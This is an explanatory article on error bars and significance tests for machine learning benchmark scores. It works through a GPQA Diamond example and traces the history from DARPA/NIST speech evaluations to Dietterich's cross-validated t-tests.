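# Why machine learning research reports scores without error bars

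## What an error bar on a benchmark score measures

Machine learning researchers judge their systems largely by benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule for comparing systems, such as a few hundred exam questions with one point for each right answer. Research papers and leaderboards (public tables that rank systems by score) usually report each score as a point estimate, a single number with no range around it. An error bar adds a range that shows how far the score might move on other questions or in another run. Authors in other sciences commonly report error bars, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends doing the same for language models. Most machine learning authors have not reported them, though exceptions go back to the speech recognition evaluations of the 1980s.

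Suppose two language models answer the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond, a hard multiple-choice test in biology, physics and chemistry. The first gets 158 right (79.8%) and the second gets 166 (83.8%). Is the second model better? A leaderboard would rank it higher, and real leaderboards rank models on smaller gaps than this. On Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, where one question is worth about half a percentage point, two settings of GPT-6 Astra lead with 96.3% and 96.1%, followed by Gemini 3.8 Flash with 95.3%.

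### The range around one score

The usual calculation treats the 198 questions as a random draw from a much larger pool of similar questions. Had the draw gone differently, the first model would have met some easier questions and some harder ones, and its score would have moved. The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates, caused by this sampling. For a share p of right answers on n independent questions,

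standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The term p(1 − p) is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions. For the first model, the standard error is √(0.798 × 0.202/198), or about 2.9 percentage points. In a bell curve, 95% of values fall within 1.96 standard errors of the mean, so multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of ±5.6 points. The range is 74.2% to 85.4%, which includes the second model's score.

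This range is a 95% confidence interval. If someone repeatedly drew 198 fresh questions and computed the interval each time, about 95% of those intervals would contain the model's accuracy on the whole pool. The 95% describes how often the method succeeds over many repetitions, though many people misread it as the chance that this particular interval is right. The review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that a high proportion of respondents overstate the certainty that an interval contains the true value.

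The formula is also an approximation, and it gives intervals that are too narrow on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests with known true accuracies and found that at 100 questions the nominal 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. At a perfect score the interval shrinks to zero width, as if there were no uncertainty, which is especially a problem for safety tests in which no failure occurs. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which for the first model runs from 73.7% to 84.8%. The choice of interval makes little difference with 198 questions and a score near 80%. It matters more near 100%, where the best models now score. The top score in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* table, which the company has archived because performance has saturated, is 95.45%.

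Authors use the same kind of bar for a standard deviation, a standard error or a confidence interval, so a reader also has to check which one it shows. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs GPQA Diamond itself, draws one standard error on each side of the mean. A 95% interval would be about twice as wide.

### The range around a difference

Comparing the two models requires an error bar on the gap between their scores. If the scores were independent, as they would be had each model answered a different set of questions, their standard errors of 2.9 and 2.6 points would combine as the root of the sum of squares, giving 3.9. The 95% interval for the 4.0-point gap would then run from −3.5 to 11.6 points, with zero well inside it. A significance test calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. Here that is about three times in ten,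 above the conventional threshold of one in twenty.

But the models answered the same questions, so a paired comparison can match their results item by item. Suppose both were right on 152 questions and both wrong on 26, while only the second was right on 14 and only the first on 6. Each question counts as +1 if only the second model was right, −1 if only the first was, and 0 otherwise. The average is still 4.0 points, but its standard error is only 2.2, so the interval narrows to ±4.4 and runs from −0.4 to 8.4. It narrows because questions that are hard for everyone add noise to both scores in the unpaired calculation but cancel in the paired one.

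The interval still just includes zero. Only 20 questions separate the models, so it is safer to count directly. If the models were equally good, each of the 20 would be a coin toss, and a split at least as uneven as 14 to 6, in either direction, would occur about 12% of the time. This is the reasoning behind McNemar's test. The second model is probably the better choice, but the evidence is weak.

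How much pairing helps depends on how often the models agree, which can't be determined from the two totals. With scores of 158 and 166, the second model may have answered every question the first did and eight more, a result that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. Or the models may have differed on 72 questions, with the second right on 40 and the first on 32, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. Checking whether two published intervals overlap doesn't help either. Raschka's tutorial on confidence intervals for classifiers explains that a difference can be significant even when the intervals overlap, so the test requires the interval of the difference itself. An outsider who wants to compare two models properly therefore needs the question-by-question results.

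Without them, a reader can use a rule of thumb. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that, with one answer per question, the standard error of a paired difference is usually close to that of a single model's score. By that rule, the range here would be about ±5.6 points, so the 14-to-6 split is a rather favourable case.

Failing to reach the threshold does not show that the models are equal either. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a difference of a given size when it exists. If the true gap were 4 points and the models disagreed as often as they do here, a test with 198 questions would detect it a little less than half the time. Raising that to the customary 80% would take about 480 questions. In Miller's example, which also uses 198 questions but under less favorable assumptions about how difficulty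 varies, the smallest gap the test could reliably detect was 13.2 points with one answer per question from each model and 7.5 points with ten.

### Sources of variation

Collecting ten answers to each question can make a score more precise even though the questions stay the same. Language models normally pick their words at random from a weighted list, so the same model can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Wang calls this prediction noise and separates it from data noise, which comes from the draw of questions. The total variance is the sum of the two. Averaging over repeated answers reduces only the prediction noise, but this was typically the larger part in Wang's paired comparisons, so the extra answers often add a lot of precision. Miller advises against trying to remove the noise by setting the model to give its single most likely answer, since this changes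 the model's behaviour and can move the variation from the answers into the questions.

Training also adds variation. The random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in a run, determines a neural network's starting weights and the order in which it sees its examples. The data split determines which examples are used for training and which for testing. Tuning, the search for good settings, also varies, since one team may try ten configurations and another a thousand. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, varied these one at a time on five tasks. Redrawing the data changed the scores most. Starting weights generally contributed less than half as much variance, and tuning contributed about as much as starting weights. On the classification tasks, the simple formula above predicted the effect of redrawing the data fairly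 well, which suggests that the limited size of the test set was the main source of that variation.

Whether variation from training matters depends on the claim. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, distinguishes comparing two finished predictors from comparing two learning algorithms. A hospital choosing between two existing models can ignore what another seed would have produced, but a paper proposing a new training method has to account for it because its readers will train their own models.

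The last source is the grader and the instructions around the test, which can affect even multiple-choice scores. Epoch AI gives no points for an answer in the wrong format, and under that rule Yi-34B-Chat scored 15% on GPQA Diamond, where blind guessing earns 25%. For one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Epoch AI measured 55% ± 3 over 16 runs, compared with a published score of 65%. It attributes the gap, which is more than three standard errors, to differences in evaluation settings.

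A second language model, the judge, often grades free-form answers, and the choice of judge can be the largest source of error in the score. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) graded 141 items from a safety benchmark with three judges. Differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score, and disagreements over particular items for another 16.7%. Adding questions narrows the printed interval but does not reduce the error from the choice of judge, so the interval can miss the true score more often on a large test than on a small one.

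Each way of computing an error bar lets some of these things vary and holds the rest still:

| How the range is computed | Sources it covers | Sources it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error across questions | Draw of questions; sampling of answers | Seed, split, tuning, choice of grader |
| Spread over repeated runs of one model on the same questions | Sampling of answers | Draw of questions, seed, split, tuning, choice of grader |
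| Spread over training runs with new seeds and the same test set | Seed; sampling of answers | Draw of questions, split, tuning, choice of grader |
| Spread over training runs with new splits, seeds and tuning | Seed, split, tuning; draw of questions within the dataset | Choice of grader |
| Messing's combined estimate | Draw of questions; sampling of answers; prompt; choice of grader | Seed, split, tuning |

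The first two rows are easy to confuse. Wang finds this mistake in Terminal-Bench, an AI agent benchmark with fewer than 100 tasks, because its confidence intervals are based only on repeated runs. Such an interval can be very narrow and still not indicate how well the model would do on another hundred tasks.

### This set of questions, or questions like them

Whether the error bar should account for the draw of questions depends on what the score estimates. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) named the two possibilities in February 2026. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of its guide to statistical models for AI evaluation, defines benchmark accuracy as performance on the questions in the benchmark and generalized accuracy as performance across the broader universe of similar questions.

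If each of the two imaginary models always gave the same answer to a given question, their benchmark accuracies would have no uncertainty. The second model would simply have answered eight more of these 198 questions correctly. The ±4.4 points apply to generalized accuracy. NIST illustrates the distinction with GPQA Diamond and notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. It also points out that the simple formula, which is valid for generalized accuracy, gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy.

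Most readers of a leaderboard want generalized accuracy, since they don't need a model to answer those particular 198 questions. Wang mentions two exceptions where the goal is to solve the specific items: a driving test with published questions, and famous unsolved problems.

Few benchmarks draw their questions at random. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used random sampling of items. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), GPQA Diamond keeps only the questions that two independent experts both answered correctly and most of the non-expert validators got wrong. Miller acknowledges the lack of random sampling and describes his pool of questions as hypothetical and unseen. For a filtered test like GPQA Diamond, the most defensible reading is that the interval estimates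 how much the score would move if the same people wrote and filtered another 198 questions in the same way, rather than if the questions came from science in general. A real application will differ from the test by more than a new set of such questions would, so the interval is better treated as a minimum for the uncertainty.

### Faults that no error bar covers

A score can have a small error bar even when the test measures the wrong thing. Bean and colleagues use the term construct validity for the degree to which a score is evidence about the ability it is supposed to represent. One of their examples is AIME, a mathematics competition that forbids calculators and so uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score therefore does not predict how well a model will handle larger numbers. Adding another thousand AIME questions would narrow the error bar but would not fix this problem.

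Broken questions cause a similar problem. Experts used a method from *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) to search nine widely used benchmarks for invalid questions, and up to 84% of the questions it flagged were flawed. The problem was worse in SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen from those that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks had tests that reject correct solutions, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. The best score at the time was 80.9%, for which the simple formula gives an error bar of ±3.4 points.

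Leaked test data is harder to detect. If the questions, or close copies, were in a model's training data, the model may recall answers that it could not have worked out. To prevent this, NIST announced a testing programme in July 2026 that keeps the test data away from developers (PYMNTS, *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*). An error bar doesn't reveal a leak, because leaked answers push the score of every run in the same direction. A leak can even make the error bar narrower. If the first model had memorised the answers to 20 of the 40 questions it missed, its score would rise from 79.8% to 89.9%, and its 95% interval would shrink from ±5.6 points to ±4.2.

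## The DARPA evaluations and their significance tests, 1986 to the 1990s

Machine learning took much of its way of scoring systems from American speech and language research. In the mid-1980s the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, began having its speech contractors test their systems on shared data, with one agreed metric and a neutral scorer. Researchers now call this arrangement the common task framework. By 1990 the scorer had added significance tests to its software, so the later habit of reporting scores alone did not come from organisers ignoring statistics.

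### Pierce's criticism and Wayne's answer

In 1966 a committee under John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories, told the US government that it saw no immediate prospect of useful machine translation. American funding agencies grew less interested in the subject, as Church and Liberman (2021) recall in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, and in 1968 the field's professional society dropped machine translation from its name. Pierce turned to speech in a 1969 letter, *Whither Speech Recognition?*, which compared the field's appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour," he wrote. He also called the work "an experience, not an experiment", because researchers built elaborate systems that did little or failed in obscure ways, and nobody learned anything definite from them.

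The computational linguist Kenneth Church blames these attacks for a funding winter that lasted until Charles Wayne of DARPA restarted funding in the mid-1980s. Church (2017) writes in *Emerging trends* that Wayne's new idea was to emphasise evaluation, which protected a programme from the charge of glamour and deceit. Church thinks no other kind of programme could have won funding at the time, at least in America. "Winter" is a little strong for speech, since DARPA had run a speech understanding programme from 1971 to 1976.

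In his 2010 obituary of the speech researcher Frederick Jelinek and in later lectures, the University of Pennsylvania linguist Mark Liberman explained how the design met Pierce's objections. A neutral agent applied an objective metric to shared data, so a contractor could not rely on an impressive demonstration alone. When the results came out, contractors also had to explain their methods to DARPA and to one another, so they learned from each other in every round. Some complained that the process was like being back in first grade. The statistician David Donoho, who drew on Liberman's lectures for *50 Years of Data Science* (2017), summarized the framework as three ingredients: a public training dataset, a set of enrolled competitors, and a referee who keeps the test data out of their reach and reports each competitor's score.

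Church and Liberman both made their careers in the field that Wayne revived, which may have influenced their accounts, and we can't know what else DARPA might have funded in the 1980s. But the two accounts agree that the evaluations had to convince a sceptical sponsor, and that a number from a neutral party could do so.

### A hundred sentences in March 1987

The contractors discussed the first benchmark tests in the autumn of 1986 and ran them the following March. The National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, was the neutral party. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests* (Pallett, 1987) set out the rules for the two sites that received the recorded test material, Carnegie Mellon University and the company BBN. Their systems had to transcribe sentences from the Resource Management corpus, which had a vocabulary of roughly a thousand words. Word error rate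 came to be the dominant metric in such tests. It is the number of words the system substituted, dropped or inserted, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript.

The corpus designers had intended 1,200 test sentences for systems that adapt to one speaker and another 1,200 for systems that must handle any speaker. In January 1987 the contractors, the Bureau and the DARPA programme manager cut each set to 100, partly because processing took so long. Pallett reports that in a side test with live speakers, the systems got through three to five sentences in half an hour. At that rate, 1,200 sentences would have taken five to eight days of continuous running.

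The smaller set gave much less precise error rates. The 100 sentences for speaker-independent systems contained 836 words. For a system that gets 10% of its words wrong, the simple standard-error formula gives a 95% interval of about ±2.0 percentage points. With 1,200 sentences of the same length, it would have been about ±0.6. Both intervals are too narrow, because the formula treats every word as an independent trial and these words came from only ten speakers.

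Pallett asked the contractors for percentages of correct words and sentences, along with timing figures, but not for a significance test. He let each site use its own scoring software. The rules also let contractors rerun the same test sentences to show the effect of a different grammar or algorithm, and he acknowledged that such extensive use amounted to training on the test material.

### Gillick and Cox's two tests

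Two years later, in *Some statistical issues in the comparison of speech recognition algorithms*, Gillick and Cox (1989) proposed two ways to test whether two algorithms' error rates on the same data differ by a statistically significant amount. Laurence Gillick worked at Dragon Systems, a speech company that later entered the DARPA evaluations.

The first was McNemar's test, which the statistician Quinn McNemar had published in 1947. In the GPQA Diamond example, it discards the 178 questions on which the two imaginary models were both right or both wrong, and calculates how often 20 fair coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as 14 to 6.

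Twenty tosses can come out in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 equally likely sequences. The number with exactly 14 heads is 38,760, and adding those with 15, 16 and so on up to 20 brings the total to 60,460. Since a 14-to-6 split in favour of the first model would have been just as surprising, the test doubles the count:

p = 2 × 60,460 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.115

Textbooks also give a shortcut for larger counts, which squares the difference between the two numbers and divides by their sum. Here it gives (14 − 6)²/20 = 3.2, for a p-value of 0.07. Subtracting 1 from the difference before squaring, a standard correction for small counts, brings the p-value back to 0.12. If one question had gone the other way, making the split 15 to 5, the exact p-value would have been 0.04, below the conventional threshold.

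The coin-toss argument requires errors on different items to be independent. Gillick and Cox therefore recommended McNemar's test mainly for recognisers of isolated words. In connected speech, a recogniser uses each word to help predict the next, so one mistake often leads to another. For this case they proposed a matched-pairs test, which can handle dependent errors.

Treating neighbouring word errors as independent can make a large difference to a significance test. Suppose two recognisers transcribe 198 sentences. In 14 sentences the first recogniser gets two neighbouring words wrong that the second gets right, in 6 the reverse happens, and otherwise their errors match. Counted by word, the second recogniser alone got 28 right and the first alone got 12 right. McNemar's test on those 40 words gives a p-value of about 0.017, which overstates the evidence because the errors came in pairs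 and there were only 20 separate events, split 14 to 6.

The matched-pairs test avoids this by cutting the speech into segments long enough that errors in one don't affect errors in the next. A segment can be a whole sentence, or a stretch between places where both systems were right. For each segment the test takes d, the first system's word errors minus the second's. It then compares the average of d with its own standard error:

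W = d̄ / (s/√n)

where n is the number of segments and s is the standard deviation of d across them. If the systems were equally good and n is large, W would follow a bell curve centred on zero, and values beyond ±1.96 would be rare enough to count as significant. In the example, d is +2 in 14 sentences, −2 in 6 and 0 in the other 178. The average is 0.081 extra errors per sentence and its standard error is 0.045, so W is 1.80 and the p-value is about 0.07. That is lower than the exact 0.12 because the bell curve is only a rough approximation when just 20 segments differ. Still, it is much closer than 0.017, and it falls on the same side of the threshold.

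This is the same paired calculation that Miller recommends for language models, but it uses errors in a segment instead of points on a question. It also has a practical advantage over McNemar's test on sentences, which counts a sentence with one wrong word the same as a sentence with seven.

Test sets at the time were small, and other researchers looked for ways to get more information from them. McNemar's test uses only whether each answer was right. Later in 1989, Marcus's *Significance tests for comparing speech recognizer performance using small test sets* proposed taking into account how confident each recogniser was in its answers, using paired versions of the sign test, the signed-rank test and the t-test.

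### NIST puts the tests in its software

NIST quickly produced a program that ran two significance tests on benchmark results, which Pallett, Fisher and Fiscus (1990) presented in *Tools for the analysis of benchmark speech recognition tests*. They wanted a standard implementation that would be uniformly available to system developers as well as the organiser. NIST maintained the program for years. A later version, documented in NIST's *sc_stats* manual (*sc_stats.1*, 1997), compares two or more recognisers that have run on identical test data and offers McNemar's test, the matched-pairs test and several others.

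By the November 1992 evaluations, NIST was running four significance tests on each pair of systems. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues explain in *Benchmark Tests for the DARPA Spoken Language Program* that the two newer tests use each speaker's error rate, so they are especially sensitive to the number of speakers in the test set.

| Test | What it counts | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| McNemar | Whether the system got the whole sentence right | Sentence |
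| Matched pairs | Difference in word errors | Segment of a sentence |
| Sign | Which system had the lower word error rate | Speaker |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | Which system had the lower word error rate, with larger differences weighing more | Speaker |

NIST published the results as a grid with a row and a column for each system. Each cell contained the name of the better system if a test found a significant difference, or the word "same" if it didn't.

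The system with the lowest error rate did not always have a statistically significant lead, which a ranked list would not have shown. In the November 1992 test of speech from the *Wall Street Journal* with a vocabulary of 5,000 words, Carnegie Mellon had the lowest word error rate of the six systems, 6.9%, and the worst had 15.0%. Carnegie Mellon's lead over each of the other five was significant on all four significance tests. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words it again came first, but its lead over BBN was significant only on the matched-pairs test. In a test of spontaneous questions about air travel, BBN came first with an error rate of 4.3% and Carnegie Mellon came second, but the difference was not significant on three of the four tests.

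Pallett and colleagues concluded from the two close results that the differences between the systems were "very small". This doesn't quite follow, since a small test set can also produce a result of "same". Their own trial of a "stress test", in which contractors did not know in advance what kind of speech they would get, was too small. Its 320 recordings fell into five subsets of 60 or 80, each with four speakers, and many of the paired tests were inconclusive. A two-sided sign test with four speakers can never reach the usual threshold, because even if one system does better on all four, chance would produce a result that lopsided one time in eight.

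This was a dry run and did not count towards the official results, but the main tests had a milder form of the same problem. In the 1993 round, the French laboratory LIMSI had the lowest error rate on the main large-vocabulary test. *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues) reported that neither LIMSI's lead over Cambridge University nor the difference between Cambridge and Carnegie Mellon was significant. (DARPA was then called ARPA.) The test had ten speakers, so one system had to beat the other on at least nine of them for a sign test to show a significant difference.

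Three of the ten speakers also happened to talk fast, at 165 to 175 words a minute, while the rest spoke at about 115 to 145. All three had unusually high error rates. Pallett and colleagues wrote that larger test sets would have been more informative, and that with more speakers, fast talkers would be less likely to make up so large a share. Most of the noise came from which speakers were sampled, and these speakers correspond to the questions in a language model evaluation today.

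### Tests on differences, no error bars on scores

All four tests compare two systems, and none gives a range for a single system's error rate. This omission violated NIST's own policy at the time, which required a quantitative statement of uncertainty with every measurement result. The recommended procedure was to estimate a standard uncertainty for each source of error, combine them, and multiply the result by two to get roughly a 95% interval.

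Pallett and colleagues admitted that the speech scores did not comply, because the scoring software pooled all speakers' words into one error rate without estimating its variance. They proposed changing the software to estimate at least the variation between speakers, but expected a full account to be difficult because accent, speaking rate, microphone, vocabulary and the choice of training data all affect the result. They also recognized that the omission would be a problem for readers without the detailed output of both systems, who cannot run paired tests and must rely on the uncertainty of each score.

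The framework that machine learning inherited already had the gap that Miller and others are now trying to fill, and NIST's engineers had noticed it by 1993.

### Message understanding and document retrieval

Two related evaluations adopted statistics in different ways. In one of them, the Message Understanding Conferences, a DARPA-funded series that began in 1987, systems read short reports and filled in forms with facts from them. The reports for the fourth conference, in 1992, were about terrorism in Latin America. The organisers scored recall, the share of the correct facts that a system found, and precision, the share of its answers that were correct. These scores are ratios over the whole test set, so the simple formula doesn't apply to them.

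Nancy Chinchor's paper in the proceedings, *The Statistical Significance of the MUC-4 Results*, therefore used a method called approximate randomisation. If two systems are equally good, it should not matter which one produced which answer. For each report, the method swaps the two systems' answers with a probability of one half, and it then recalculates the gap between their overall scores. After thousands of these shuffles, the p-value is the share that produced a gap at least as large as the real one. In the 14-to-6 example, swaps affect the gap only on the 20 questions where the models differed, so each shuffle amounts to 20 coin tosses and the p-value is again about 12%. The method's advantage is that it works for almost any metric.

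Document retrieval researchers have promoted shared tasks since the 1960s, as Church and Hestness (2019) point out in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*. When NIST and DARPA started the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) in 1992, a typical round had 50 search topics, and researchers soon asked how far the results depended on them. Jean Tague-Sutcliffe and James Blustein analysed the third round in *A Statistical Analysis of the TREC-3 Data*. They found that scores varied more between topics than between systems, and that many of the systems near the top did not differ significantly. Later fields had no single custom to copy, because in speech the scoring software ran the significance tests, in message understanding the conference published them with the results, and in retrieval members of the research community did the analysis separately from the standard scoring.

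### Why the ranked number travelled further

Researchers adopted scores much more widely than significance tests. According to Church and Hestness, few computational linguistics papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but a decade later almost all did. Leaderboards followed in language, speech and vision. Church and Hestness think leaderboards should show which differences are significant, but observe that they "rarely report error bars".

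Speech researchers may have quoted the error rate and left out NIST's grid of significance tests partly because of the form of the results. Church and Hestness note that a single figure for each system makes a ranked table easy to produce. They report that the founders of SPEC, a benchmark for computer hardware that began in 1988, deliberately reduced many measurements to one number because too many would overwhelm buyers. NIST's grids could not be reduced this way. The main test of 1993 had eleven systems, or 55 pairs, and four tests on each pair gave 220 verdicts. These verdicts also did not add up to a ranking. LIMSI did not differ significantly from Cambridge, nor Cambridge from Carnegie Mellon, but LIMSI could still have differed significantly from Carnegie Mellon. The appeal of simple tables is documented, but that it led speech researchers to leave out the grid is a plausible inference.

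Another possible explanation is the division of labour. NIST collected every contractor's output and ran the tests, while the contractors wrote the papers. An author outside the evaluation who wanted to compare a new system with a published one usually had only the published error rate, and so could not have run a paired test. Pallett and colleagues remarked that the detailed data was often missing.

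Lack of data explains why authors did not test their systems against a rival's, but not why they did not test them against their own baselines. An author who compares a new method with an old one in the same laboratory has both sets of output, and NIST gave the testing software away. ISIP's *4.3.6 Scoring*, a speech recognition tutorial, shows students how to run NIST's matched-pairs test on two versions of one recogniser. Habit may have mattered more in these comparisons. When evaluation moved from an annual event into ordinary papers, authors began computing the scores that the evaluation's organisers had computed before, but no one required them to run the significance tests as well.

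The sponsors' wishes probably played a part too. Liberman's lectures give two reasons why the framework worked for funders: it let money start to flow, because the projects were safe from Pierce's charge, and it kept the money flowing, because funders could measure progress over time. They wanted to see error rates fall from year to year. There is no evidence that anyone at DARPA discouraged error bars, and NIST's policy called for them. But each year had a new test set, so the paired tests could not be used to compare scores from different years. That comparison needed a range around each score, which the software did not produce.

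On the written questions in the air travel tests, the best system's error rate rose from 6.5% in 1992 to 9.3% in 1993. It fell from 6.5% to 6.0% on questions that made sense without context, but rose from 6.4% to 13.8% on those that depended on earlier questions. Pallett and colleagues suspected that the questions had become harder, because some that earlier tests would have excluded now counted as answerable under a longer rulebook. They also wrote that the significance of the small differences between systems in 1993 was "not known".

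Finally, researchers began to score their own systems between official tests. Liberman recalls that people who had objected to a test twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour, since the scoring was automatic and the code was public. Progress came from many small improvements, and a gain of 1% could be cause for celebration. On a test of 836 words, a gain of one percentage point is well within the noise. Researchers could still make progress this way if enough of the small gains were real, and error rates did fall a great deal over the years. But a group that checks its score every hour gets used to seeing it without a significance test. Donoho's three ingredients, written down some thirty years after Wayne's programme began, include a referee who reports each entry's accuracy but do not include a significance test.

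## Machine learning adopts and disputes significance tests, 1987 to 2009

Unlike DARPA's speech contractors, most machine learning researchers of the 1980s had no sponsor that insisted on evaluations and no neutral party to run them. In 1987 David Aha and graduate students at the University of California, Irvine, set up a public archive of datasets, as Drummond and Japkowicz recall in *Warning*. It grew into the UCI repository, where anyone with a new learning algorithm could download the data others had used. The repository supplied public data, the first of Donoho's three ingredients, but there was no referee. Researchers got the right answers along with the examples, divided the data into training and test portions themselves, and reported their own scores.

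### The call for experiments

In 1988 Pat Langley argued for more focus on performance testing in "Machine Learning as an Experimental Science", an editorial in the journal *Machine Learning*. He soon expanded it into a workshop paper with Dennis Kibler. According to Drummond's *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science (Revisited)*, Kibler and Langley believed experiments were worthwhile only if they helped explain why a learning method succeeds or fails, and they mentioned statistical tests only briefly. Other researchers adopted performance testing more readily than they tried to explain the results. Once the UCI datasets were available, tables comparing algorithms became common.

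Many papers still included very little evaluation. Salzberg (1997), in *On Comparing Classifiers*, cites two 1996 surveys of neural network research. Prechelt reviewed nearly 200 papers on learning algorithms and found that 29% of the new algorithms had not been tried on any real problem, and only 8% had been compared with more than one alternative on real data. Flexer found that only 3 of 43 studies in leading journals used a separate dataset for tuning. Without one, researchers may choose settings that happen to suit their test examples, which makes the score too high, and an error bar around that score would be centred too high as well.

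Researchers who had compared their algorithm with no more than one other were unlikely to have considered the standard error of any comparison, though neither survey was about error bars.

### Too many comparisons

Salzberg's own complaint was about papers that did use significance tests. He described a recent study that compared fourteen variations of several algorithms with a default classifier on eleven datasets. That made 154 comparisons, and its authors called a difference significant if its p-value was below 0.05. Even if all the algorithms had been equally good, they could have expected 154 × 0.05 = 7.7 significant results. If the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one would have been

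1 − 0.95¹⁵⁴ ≈ 0.9996

To bring that chance down to 5%, each comparison would have needed a threshold of about 0.0003. Statisticians call this adjustment the Bonferroni correction.

An author can correct for the comparisons in their own paper, but not for those that other people make. Salzberg imagined 100 researchers separately comparing the same two equally good algorithms. About five would find a significant difference by chance and publish it, while the others would move on. In drug testing, another team can check such a result on new patients. The UCI datasets were fixed, so repeating an experiment with the same settings gave the same result, even if it was due to chance. Salzberg also wanted researchers to count every adjustment during tuning as a separate experiment, though few reported how many they had made.

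He wrote that papers introducing a creative idea or showing that something was feasible might not need significance tests, and that judging such work by the standards of a comparative study could suppress it.

### Cross-validation and the t-test

Researchers who wanted to test a difference properly also faced a technical obstacle. Many datasets were too small for a separate test set, so they used cross-validation. In the ten-fold version, they divided the data into ten parts, or folds, trained on nine and tested on the tenth, and repeated this until each fold had been the test set once. Comparing two algorithms this way gives ten differences in score, one per fold. The paired t-test divides the average difference by its standard error, s/√10, where s is the standard deviation of the ten differences. The difference is significant at the 5% level if this ratio lies beyond ±2.26.

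Dividing by √10 is right only if the ten differences are independent, and they aren't, because any two training sets share eight of their nine parts. Dietterich (1998), in *Approximate Statistical Tests for Comparing Supervised Classification Learning Algorithms*, explains the problem with a two-fold example. Suppose a dataset contains a large cluster of points from one class and a small cluster from another, and the algorithm gives each new point the class of its nearest neighbour. If the whole small cluster falls into one half, the algorithm does badly in both runs, because in one it has never seen the small class and in the other it sometimes mistakes members of the large class for members of the small one. If the small cluster is divided evenly, the algorithm does well in both runs, so the two scores rise and fall together.

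Even a weak correlation matters. If each difference has variance σ² and any two have correlation ρ, the variance of the average over k folds is

σ²(1 + (k − 1)ρ)/k

With ten folds and a correlation of only 0.05 between them, the variance of their mean is 45% larger than it would be for independent folds. The correlation also makes the spread between folds underestimate σ², the variance of a single fold's result, by 5%. The two errors raise the t-test's rate of false positives, meaning significant results when there is no real difference, from 5% to about 10%.

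### Dietterich's five tests

Dietterich measured how often five tests gave false positives by applying them to pairs of algorithms that were equally good. He first used simulated algorithms that each did badly on a different half of the population, so that an unbalanced sample would make one look better. He then used two real algorithms, the nearest-neighbour method and C4.5, which builds decision trees. On each of three tasks, he damaged the better one until their average error rates matched.

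| Test | Data used | False positives | Training runs per algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar | One split into training and test data | Never above the 5% target | 1 |
| Difference of two proportions | One split, ignoring that both algorithms faced the same items | Too many in some simulations, acceptable on the three tasks | 1 |
| Resampled t-test | Many random splits | Far too many in the simulations | One per split |
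| Ten-fold cross-validated t-test | Ten folds | Acceptable in the simulations, up to twice the target on the tasks | 10 |
| 5×2 cross-validated t-test | Five random divisions into halves | Acceptable | 10 |

The resampled t-test, which Dietterich called the most popular in the field, did worst, and he wrote that nobody should use it. The ten-fold test had too high a false-positive rate but was the best at detecting real differences, so he still recommended it to researchers who cared more about missing a difference than about a false alarm. *Block-regularized 5×2 Cross-validated McNemar's Test for Comparing Two Classification Algorithms* (2023) likewise reported a false-positive rate above 5% for the k-fold t-test on every dataset but one.

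The last test in the table was Dietterich's own invention. The researcher divides the data into random halves, trains both algorithms on each half and tests them on the other, which gives two differences, and does this five times. For each division i, sᵢ² is the sum of the squared distances of the two differences from their mean. The test statistic is

t = d₁ / √((s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)/5)

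where d₁ is the very first difference. Values beyond ±2.57 are significant.

Suppose the second algorithm leads by 4 and 2 percentage points in the first division, 5 and 1 in the second, 3 and 3 in the third, 6 and 2 in the fourth, and 1 and 3 in the fifth. The values of s² are 2, 8, 0, 8 and 2, which average 4, so t = 4/√4 = 2.0. This result is not significant, although the second algorithm won all ten comparisons. An ordinary t-test that treated the ten differences as independent would give t = 5.8.

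The numerator uses only one difference because Dietterich had found that the average over the folds was occasionally far off, which made t too large. Using only one makes the result depend on the order of the divisions. If the fourth had come first, t would have been 6/2 = 3.0, which is significant. Ethem Alpaydın published a version in 1999 that uses all ten differences, and Demšar describes it as more robust in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (2006). Alpaydın's version gives 2.85 in this example, below its threshold of 4.74.

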